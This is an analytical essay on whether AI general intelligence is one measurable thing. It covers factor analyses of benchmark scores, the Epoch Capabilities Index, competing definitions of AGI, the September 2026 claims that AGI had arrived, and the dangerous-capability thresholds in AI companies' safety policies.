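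*AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a single factor even in tests of creativity. It accounts for 81.5 per cent of the variance among 83 models in six creative domains, and 76.8 per cent after removing the effect of fluid reasoning. Models may have a broad creative ability distinct from reasoning. But almost any set of AI tests may also produce a strong factor, which would make each new one less impressive.

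### Is the factor getting weaker?

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Most models lacked some scores, but 19 had results on the same five benchmarks, and among these the first component explained 90 per cent of the variance. Krakauer then grouped the models by release date and repeated the analysis with four benchmarks. The first component explained 92 per cent of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent for the next six months, and 64 per cent after that. He suggests that developers at first all followed the same approach of larger models and more data, and later began to specialise.

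The last figure, 64 per cent, comes from only four models and four benchmarks. In a sample that size, unrelated scores would give a first component of about 60 per cent on average, so the figure is almost no evidence of a general factor. On five benchmarks, the share fell from 92 to 77 per cent between the two middle periods, but each period had only seven models. The factor may be weakening, but these samples are too small to establish that, and none of Krakauer's significance tests supports a second factor.

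Krakauer also removed the first component and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that abilities trade off against one another beneath the general factor, but most of the negative correlation is also a result of arithmetic. The first component weights the five benchmarks nearly equally, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average from its scores. After that subtraction, a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. For five benchmarks with equal variance, the resulting average correlation is exactly −0.25. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, which suggests that they share something that the other benchmarks do not.

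### Other sources of a general factor

The simplest alternative explanation for the correlation between benchmark scores is progress over time, since a model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at nearly everything. Krakauer corrected for this by subtracting the score expected for each model's release date. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so progress explains only part of the correlation.

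Size could have a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 19 language and reasoning tasks and argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. Kearns also fitted a model that included size and stretched the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. Three factors, explaining 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance, then replaced the dominant factor, which had explained 72 per cent. But stretching the scale without including size gave almost the same result. The number of factors therefore depends partly on whether a rise from 90 to 95 per cent counts as a bigger improvement than one from 50 to 55.

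*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found a general factor that rose steadily with model size, plus smaller factors for particular benchmarks. Many of the entries are modified copies of a few base models, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

Training data can also link abilities. Developers train models on overlapping collections of internet text that mix chemistry, history and computer code. A model that learns more from such a collection improves at all three, even if the subjects have nothing else in common.

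The benchmarks may overlap, as the tests did in Thomson's explanation of human scores. The ADeLe Team, researchers who develop AI tests, compared what the designers of 14 benchmarks set out to measure with the abilities the questions require. They found no match for nine of the benchmarks. If a test meant to measure reasoning about time actually measures general knowledge, we should expect it to correlate with another knowledge test.

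Finally, most models have scores on only some benchmarks. In its principal component analysis, Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five models whose known scores were most similar. This assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks will have similar scores on others, which is close to what the analysis is meant to test. Krakauer avoided the problem by using only models with complete scores, but this left out half his sample.

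The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that all the models in a sample have or that all of them lack, just as it would not detect a g that everyone had in equal measure.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses these correlations to construct a general index, a single number for ranking models, which has also entered discussions of AI safety. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain the method. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which measures how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is

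score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. The formula predicts a score of 27 per cent for a model with a capability of 130, 50 per cent for one at 140, 73 per cent at 150 and 88 per cent at 160. In practice only the scores are known, so researchers estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. Two models can be compared even if they took different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores connect those benchmarks. Ho and colleagues linked about 40 benchmarks and 200 models in this way.

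The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four benchmark scores to be included in the index. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160.

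The formula assumes that each model has one capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The index therefore cannot show that general intelligence exists, because it would assign each model a single number even if abilities were unrelated. Unrelated abilities would make the fit poor. The fit is good, but it reflects the same correlations that the factor studies found.

The index is also likely to be less dependable for the best models, where the inspector needs it most. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked their leaderboard of thousands of models by the general factor, after allowing for differences in how contributors trained them. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.86, and about 90 per cent of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one model from the original top 1 per cent remained in the top 1 per cent.

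### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything.

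The essentialist account predicts the deep world. In the contingent world, abilities correlate because of market demand, so the correlations support few predictions about abilities that nobody pays for. There are also intermediate possibilities, in which abilities help one another develop, as in mutualism, or share a few components without all depending on one.

Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if any good training improved everything. But specialised training might have broad effects, so this spending is not conclusive evidence.

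#### Narrow training

A more direct test is to train a model on one kind of task and see whether it improves at others. Several experiments in 2026 did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to success.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports some of the broadest gains. The researchers trained a model to predict how a computer would respond to typed commands, then tested it on predicting the results of software engineering, web searches and calls to other programs. In 100 training steps, its score on typed commands rose by 14.2 points. It also gained 11.5 points on software engineering, 11.8 on web searches and 5.0 on calls to other programs, none of which it had trained on. However, all four tasks involve predicting what a computer will do next, and the gains began within the first ten steps, so the model may partly have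 been learning what the tasks required.

Transfer between more distinct subjects is less even. In *ROSS* (2026), further training on mathematics alone improved a model's results on every test of programming and instruction-following. Further training on programming lowered the model's score on one mathematics competition by 1.8 points and raised its scores on two others by 1.6 and 2.7. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes a small model trained separately on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Training in other subjects was more likely to interfere with mathematics and science than with logic and puzzles.

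How well training transfers also depends on the training environment and method. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) compares agents that each trained in one simulated environment, such as an online shop, a household or a box-pushing puzzle. Among agents with the same starting point, those trained on simulated science experiments did best, or tied for best, in all three of the other environments. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) finds strong transfer from reinforcement learning in a single subject, but much weaker transfer when a model learns from its own corrected answers.

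These results count against the pure form of both worlds. Mathematics training should not improve programming if abilities are entirely separate, and if there is only one ability, training that raises it should not improve some subjects while harming others. The results fit a cluster-kind account better, with some abilities linked more strongly in one direction than the other. But reinforcement learning may also teach habits, such as checking an answer before giving it, that help with many tasks without adding much new ability. These experiments also mostly used small models on text tasks that a computer can mark, so the inspector can learn little from them about whether training a model to program also makes it better at deceiving people.

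#### An unfamiliar test

Epoch AI also suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor, as they should in the deep world. But outsiders do not know what a model saw in training, so they cannot be sure which benchmarks are unusual for it.

The closest attempt so far uses *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based board game. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played the game's opening section 10 or 30 times. They had the rules, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of the games would count. An experienced human player achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. The models scored far below that and showed little sign of improving with practice. They took needless damage and tried few of the available decks, even though choosing a good deck can double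 the maximum score. Epoch AI concludes that AI systems remain fairly limited by what they trained on.

This is good evidence that the models learned poorly from experience in that setting, but it doesn't test the general factor. Pupils who share a common ability can still all get low marks on a very hard exam. A test would have to check whether models with a higher general index play better. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did outscore their predecessors, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, as we would expect in the deep world, but four models from two companies are too few to show a correlation.

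Haznitrama and colleagues found a possible exception to the general factor. They gave ten models an image version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract puzzles. Scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks, but with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The models differed more clearly from people, who got 81 per cent of the image puzzles right and about 44 per cent of a text version, while the models generally did better on text. A model that matches a person on one version therefore can't be expected to match them on the other.

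### Profiles instead of one number

Most people do well on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. This makes it hard to put people and machines on one scale, because a single score can't rank a model both above and below the same person.

One extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index scores both AI models and groups of people on four dimensions: fluid reasoning, scientific knowledge, computer tasks, and older question-answering tests. In August 2026, the best models scored above every human group in scientific knowledge but below human experts in fluid reasoning. Four dimensions predicted scores withheld from the calculation better than one did. But only 6 per cent of the possible scores were available, and the calculation produced these four dimensions only after the modellers added assumptions, such as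 that experts are at least as good as average people at everything.

A different approach is to choose the abilities in advance and measure how much of each a question requires. A question about drug doses, for example, might require a lot of medical knowledge but only simple arithmetic. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced one such method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which uses 18 scales, including attention, reasoning and knowledge of various subjects. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, the researchers rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. By measuring how often a model succeeds at each level of demand, they can give it a separate score for each ability. These scores make up the model's capability profile, which researchers can use to predict its success on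 new questions.

The ADeLe Team tested such predictions for 15 models on tasks not used to fit the predictor. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method assigned the first a higher chance of success 73 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The inspector needs this kind of projection, and it can work even if general intelligence is not one thing. But someone must know what an untested task demands, which is easier for an exam question than for an attack on a power grid.

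The 18 scales need not be natural kinds either. The ADeLe team says that the initial choice of abilities is not especially important, as long as researchers check how well the resulting profiles predict performance. This is close to Dupré's view that several classifications can be objectively useful. The predictive check also limits what a conventionalist can conclude, because a bad set of scales would predict badly whatever its designers wanted.

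### Are the steps on the scale equal?

Even if one number ranked all models correctly, the differences between their scores might mean nothing. On the Celsius scale, by contrast, a 10-degree rise is the same increase in temperature wherever it starts. Epoch AI makes a similar claim for its index: a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, also holds that this family of statistical models measures ability on a scale with equal intervals.

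Gregory Lewis disagrees in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He argues that the equal steps come from the curve that the modellers chose to connect capability with scores. The index's own formula shows how this can happen. Suppose three models have capabilities of 130, 140 and 150, and replace each capability C, and each difficulty D, with

S = 2^((C − 130) ÷ 10) and T = 2^((D − 130) ÷ 10)

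The models now have values of 1, 2 and 4, so the second step is twice as large as the first. Yet the formula

score = S^β ÷ (S^β + T^β), where β = 10α ÷ ln 2

predicts exactly the same benchmark scores as before. No benchmark result could show which set of steps was correct.

The same problem affects the time horizon, the research organisation METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Lewis gives 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. In minutes, that one update added more than all previous progress combined, but in doublings it added only about 1.3, compared with more than 8 between a one-minute task and Opus 4.5. Whether progress looks explosive or steady depends on the scale, and the data don't show which scale is right.

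Lewis accepts that the order of models survives these changes, and that choosing a different curve would not greatly alter the overall picture. An inspector can therefore ignore the problem if she only wants to know whether a model ranks above an earlier one, but not if she wants to say that one model is twice as capable as another, or that progress is speeding up. Ho and colleagues hope to use the index as an early warning of AI systems accelerating their own development, and in simulations they could detect within two to three months that the rate of progress had doubled.

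A sudden bend in the trend is better evidence of a natural break than a gradual acceleration, because a smooth change of scale can remove the acceleration but not the bend. The index began to rise faster in 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Lewis notes that many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time, and that they separate models more sharply than older ones do. The bend may therefore reflect a change in the models, a change in what researchers were measuring, or both.

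## What definitions of AGI assume

A general index can rank a new model above an old one, but no score on it marks where general intelligence begins, so a definition of AGI has to set that point. Every definition mixes claims about the world with decisions about what to count, and people who use the definitions do not always distinguish the two.

### Work, levels, abilities and learning

OpenAI's charter, which Hanna and Bender (2025) quote in *The Myth of AGI*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition uses the jobs that employers pay people to do as its standard, and assumes that a machine either does those jobs better or does not. The charter doesn't specify which jobs to include or whether "most" means most occupations, hours or wages.

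If AGI is defined as a system that can do most economically valuable work, the threshold would move as wages changed. If machines translate documents for almost nothing, translation is no longer worth much, and the work that stays valuable is what machines do badly. A system could therefore take over one profession after another without ever being able to do most of the valuable work. Some forecasters avoid this by fixing the list of jobs as it stood in 2025 and asking whether AI could do more than 90 per cent of them.

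*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems by performance and breadth. An "emerging" system performs about as well as an unskilled person, and a "competent" one matches the median skilled adult. The next two levels begin at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the highest is for systems that outperform every human. Breadth is rated separately, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the paper rated the leading language models as "Emerging AGI". It reserved "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people had meant by the term, for systems that did not yet exist.

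Human performance varies, but nothing special happens at the 50th or 90th percentile. The paper also describes a good set of tests but doesn't provide one, so two evaluators could put the same model at different levels.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies a list of tasks. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten areas of ability from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human test scores and gives each 10 points. General knowledge, for example, splits into common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth 2 points each. The table gives the paper's published scores.

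| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues treat the division into ten areas as a discovery about people and the equal weights as one reasonable choice among many. Other weights would change the totals considerably. GPT-5 would score 66 per cent if the first three areas counted double, and 32 per cent if memory storage made up half the total and the other areas shared the rest equally.

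A system counts as AGI only if it scores 100 per cent, which means full marks in every area, however the areas are weighted. Whether a system has reached AGI therefore depends on which areas are included and how hard the tests are. The weights affect only how far away AGI seems.

The drawback is that every area becomes a requirement. Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories, would have lost most of the points for memory storage despite his above-average IQ. Most college graduates would also fall short, since Hendrycks and colleagues say that full marks represent mastery of all ten areas, not just a degree.

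François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. On his definition, a system gets little credit for a skill that comes from built-in knowledge or long practice. The definition assumes a real difference between having a skill and being able to learn one. People still have to choose the new tasks, how much a system may know beforehand, and which resources used in learning to count. People find the second version of ARC easy, but the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of its private problems.

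How efficient a system is depends heavily on which resources we count. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, argues that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports this as a reason for thinking that today's models do not qualify. A model that learns an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person is efficient if we count only moves, but very inefficient if we also count everything it read in training. Counting training seems fairer, but then we must also decide whether to count the evolution of the human brain.

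The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett proposed in 2025 that an AGI would be an artificial scientist. He treats intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and science as a good example of adapting to what nobody yet understands. His definition doesn't specify how much a system must discover, or how much help it may have. It also sets a high standard, since most people are not scientists.

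### The argument from behaviour

In February 2026 two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. The commentary is Chen, Belkin and colleagues' *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), and its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system has general intelligence if it does well in many domains, as individual people do. It need not be perfect, master every subject or work like a brain.
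2. Humans have general intelligence.
3. We recognise general intelligence in other people from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
4. We should judge machines by the same standard.
5. Large language models converse as people do and solve expert problems in several fields.
6. General intelligence is the best explanation of this behaviour, so these models have it.

For the fifth premise, Johnson's article for the authors' university describes three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems. The third is revolutionary discovery, which Chen and colleagues do not require because hardly any humans achieve it.

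They accept that there is no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They think this does not matter because it is enough to have clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* drew several objections from philosophers. Tim Maudlin pointed out that a big enough look-up table, with a stored answer to every possible question, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Such a table could not exist, because if ten words could plausibly come at each point in a 100-word question, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible questions, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin replied that the size does not matter, because the example shows that intelligence does not consist in behaviour.

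Maudlin is right about the table, which is a problem for anyone who defines general intelligence as performance. But the argument in *Nature* uses behaviour only as evidence of intelligence, and a table that could not exist is not a rival explanation of that behaviour. Maudlin's second example is more damaging to the argument. A shopper can normally recognise real fruit at a glance, but not if she knows that many people have been making convincing fakes. Engineers have trained language models to produce text like ours, so good text is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person. Testing models on tasks unlike anything they trained on would strengthen the evidence.

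Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to treating people and language models as equal black boxes. He argues that we know the models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and that this is enough to explain what they do. He would accept AGI only if a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. No computer could meet this condition, since its mechanism accounts for everything it does. By the same standard, people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained their behaviour. Saying that a model predicts text also explains how it produced a correct proof about as little as saying that neurons fired explains how a person did. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, says that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

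Two more objections concern the first premise. Daniel Story notes that the commentary starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, then dismisses the demand for a body as bias towards humans. A standard based on human tasks would include some that involve moving. Will Conner suggests that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues answer that an oracle that only replied to questions could still be intelligent. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether such an oracle could have *general* intelligence, which was Conner's question.

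The second premise matters most to whether general intelligence is a natural kind. Chen and colleagues mention the view that general intelligence does not exist even in humans, call it coherent and interesting, and set it aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI. Kenny Easwaran thinks setting it aside is the important step. He accepts that people are more general than thermostats, but suspects that some animals and machines have a different range of abilities from ours, neither wider nor narrower.

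Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only the claim that some machines do well at many things, because many separate abilities would explain their results just as well as a single capacity would.

In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus disagrees with some details of the argument but objects more to the question. He says human-level intelligence is "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. He also complains that the commentary moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that brings to mind the robots of science fiction.

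### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Three days after the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

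The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) confirms that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. The society, a group of AGI researchers, therefore assessed Astra against tests that others had proposed. It lists scores of 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark, 72.6 per cent on a computer-use test, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. For some older proposals, including Turing's imitation game, it had evidence only from earlier GPT models.

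It also warns against crediting Astra with other systems' work. That same month, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the society published its comparison.

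The most relevant result for Chollet's definition comes from ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the rules and aims of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent when the testing software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. This is much better evidence of learning than an exam result, but ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

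Applying each definition to these results gives different answers:

| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Undecided | Benchmark scores do not establish that it outperforms people at most paid work |
| *Levels of AGI* | Undecided | It is at least "emerging", but "competent" depends on an agreed list of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not | It would need full marks in all ten areas, including memory storage |
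| Chollet | Undecided | It learns new games efficiently, but they are one type of task |
| Bennett | Undecided | It helped to improve a result about prime numbers, which is less than doing science unaided |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | They thought that weaker models already qualified in February |

More testing could settle some of these questions. Aguilera Briones examined a typical claim that AGI has arrived because current systems outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under definitions based on performance at chosen tasks. The claim failed under Chollet's definition, partly because of the 24 per cent score on the earlier ARC test. Astra's results have largely removed that reason.

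Other disagreements are about which definition to prefer, and no benchmark can settle them. Aguilera Briones notes that the typical claim borrows the "well-educated adult" from definitions like that of Hendrycks and colleagues but drops the requirement to match the adult in every area. A supporter of the claim can reply that a system able to do most of an educated person's work should not also have to match that person's memory.

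Memory is a good example. Hendrycks and colleagues regard using very long inputs to make up for missing long-term memory as a workaround that gives an illusion of generality. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that whether a model stores memories in its internal settings or in a scratchpad is a detail, as long as it can learn and adapt. He is probably right for someone hiring an assistant, but the difference could matter to someone predicting how the system will fail, because a system that depends on notes will forget whatever it did not write down.

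### Should people stop using the term?

Hanna and Bender want readers to stop taking AGI seriously. They argue that the term has no precise meaning, that companies define it to suit their own interests, and that promises of AGI distract from social problems and help companies resist regulation. Musser describes how the term's meaning has drifted. Its early supporters meant a machine that was not limited to one task, but many people now use it to mean superintelligence or even consciousness.

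This is a good argument against announcing AGI without defining it, but it does not show that there is no general intelligence to define. People can misuse a word for something real, as sellers of patent medicines did with "electricity".

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose keeping "generality" and dropping "intelligence". They define a model's generality as its average performance on tasks drawn from an environment, without supposing that one inner property explains it. They compare three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first prepares the robot for all three games. This doesn't require assuming that only handball and badminton matter, as the second engineer does, or that there is a single "athletic intelligence" to find, as the third does.

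That separation is useful, but someone still has to weight the tasks, as with Legg and Hutter's environments. If badminton makes up 80 per cent of the total weight, a badminton specialist may have the highest average score.

Dhar and colleagues offer a second measure, which avoids averages by measuring how widely a model's successes are spread over levels of difficulty. A narrower spread counts as more general. By their formula, a system that solved every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder would be eight times as general as one that solved every task up to difficulty 4. The measure therefore makes sense only alongside a separate measure of how difficult a task the system can manage.

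The best reply to proposals to drop the term "AGI" is that vague words can still guide people. Nobody knows how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, yet a barber can use the word without confusion. "AGI" likewise helps researchers find one another and distinguish their aims from those of someone building a better chess program. Aguilera Briones points out that a definition used to coordinate people can tolerate vagueness that would make it useless for deciding whether a particular system qualifies.

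But baldness varies along one dimension, and a borderline case lies between two clear ones. Language models are far ahead of most people in mathematics and behind them at some visual puzzles, so they do not lie between a calculator and a person in that way. Even precise measurements of each ability would not tell us whether to group them with the calculator or the person.

People working on AI safety can often do without the term "AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues give separate names to AI that could engineer a pandemic, attack power grids or conduct AI research without human help, and note that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. An inspector could test for each of these abilities without first deciding whether a model is generally intelligent.

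### What each account requires of a definition

If the essentialist account is correct, a definition of AGI is a hypothesis about the underlying property, and evidence could show that it is wrong. Chemists, for example, stopped identifying gold by its colour when they found a better criterion. Evidence could not show that the charter's definition is wrong in this way, because that definition is a decision about how to use a word.

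Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google executive, comes closer to offering a hypothesis. He argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because mastering language makes an unlimited range of other tasks possible. This is false in people, since brain damage can destroy language and leave mathematical, chess and musical abilities intact. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not cleanly separate in the models. Researchers could test this by disabling a model's language ability and checking whether it could still solve problems that do not need words. If it could, that would be evidence against his view.

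On the cluster-kind account, a definition should list abilities that usually go together without requiring any one of them. Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, proposed a test like this with ten very different tasks. Success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. A system could pass with any of 56 combinations of tasks, and two systems that passed might have succeeded at only six of the same tasks.

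This allows for gaps like Molaison's, but Marcus and Brundage would also need evidence that something links the ten tasks, so that success at eight makes success at an eleventh more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues could adapt their list by lowering the pass mark and checking whether scores in the ten areas correlate in machines as they do in people. They already recommend publishing the scores for all ten areas, because a system could score 90 per cent overall and still be unable to store a new memory.

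On the conventional account, whoever writes a definition should state its purpose, its weights and who is responsible for it. The purpose affects how strict the definition should be, since false alarms are acceptable in an early warning of danger but not in a legal ruling. Aguilera Briones would also ask who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who decides that a system has met it, who can appeal and who may change it. A writer who stands to gain is not necessarily wrong, but readers need to know about the interest.

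A labour ministry, for example, could decide to treat AGI as having arrived when AI can do 90 per cent of the office jobs that existed in 2025, at lower cost and to the same standard. It could publish the tests, weight each job by the number of people who do it, and have an independent panel review the results. Critics could then argue about whether 90 per cent was too high or whether nurses should count. They had much less to dispute in the announcements of September 2026, which came from executives of the companies that sold the model and the chips. Neither man had said what evidence would have counted against his claim.

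## Thresholds and tests in AI companies' safety policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tie new safeguards in their safety policies to particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons or the automation of AI research. None of the three policies uses AGI as a threshold, so no safeguard in OpenAI's policy depended on whether executives were right when they announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. General ability matters mainly in Anthropic's policy, under which the company considers overall progress in AI capabilities when judging whether AI is speeding up AI development.

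### What the thresholds cover

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. It took effect on 8 July and was still current in December. Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A system reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use the system to develop new weapons without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists who know how. The third concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, and the fourth concerns automated research.

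OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI distinguishes High capability, which could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", from Critical capability, which could create new ones. A model reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

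Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. The levels cover dangers including weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. When the company announced the previous version in September 2025, its staff wrote of capabilities advancing "toward artificial general intelligence", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). That phrase describes where they think the technology is heading, but it does not trigger any safeguard.

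Each of the three lists omits something that another includes. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in 2025, the same year OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, whereas Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds that omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks a company has to deal with them in practice. This disagreement is about which harms are bad enough to count, and a better theory of intelligence would not settle it.

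In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, because a company that paused alone might let less careful competitors set the pace. In May, it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match more closely the danger it had in mind. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that company's April update, reports that the update added "tracked capability levels" and merged the risk areas of misalignment and AI research. None of these changes moved any policy towards a general trigger.

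### Measuring the pace of progress

Anthropic's fourth threshold covers AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of leading research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, the company assesses only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than the other fields. There are two ways to reach the threshold. One is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

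1. Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in aggregate capabilities, compared with what it would see if AI contributed little to research.
2. The automation of research could plausibly account for much of the doubling.
3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

In the February version, Anthropic referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that the progress it meant was in the models' overall capabilities.

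A general measure is useful here because direct tests have become less informative. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By August, its best tests of AI research tasks had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of the same name. A saturated test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one because both score near the top.

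Anthropic gave METR's staff eleven weeks of access to study whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* appeared on 5 November, after Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models had gained on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

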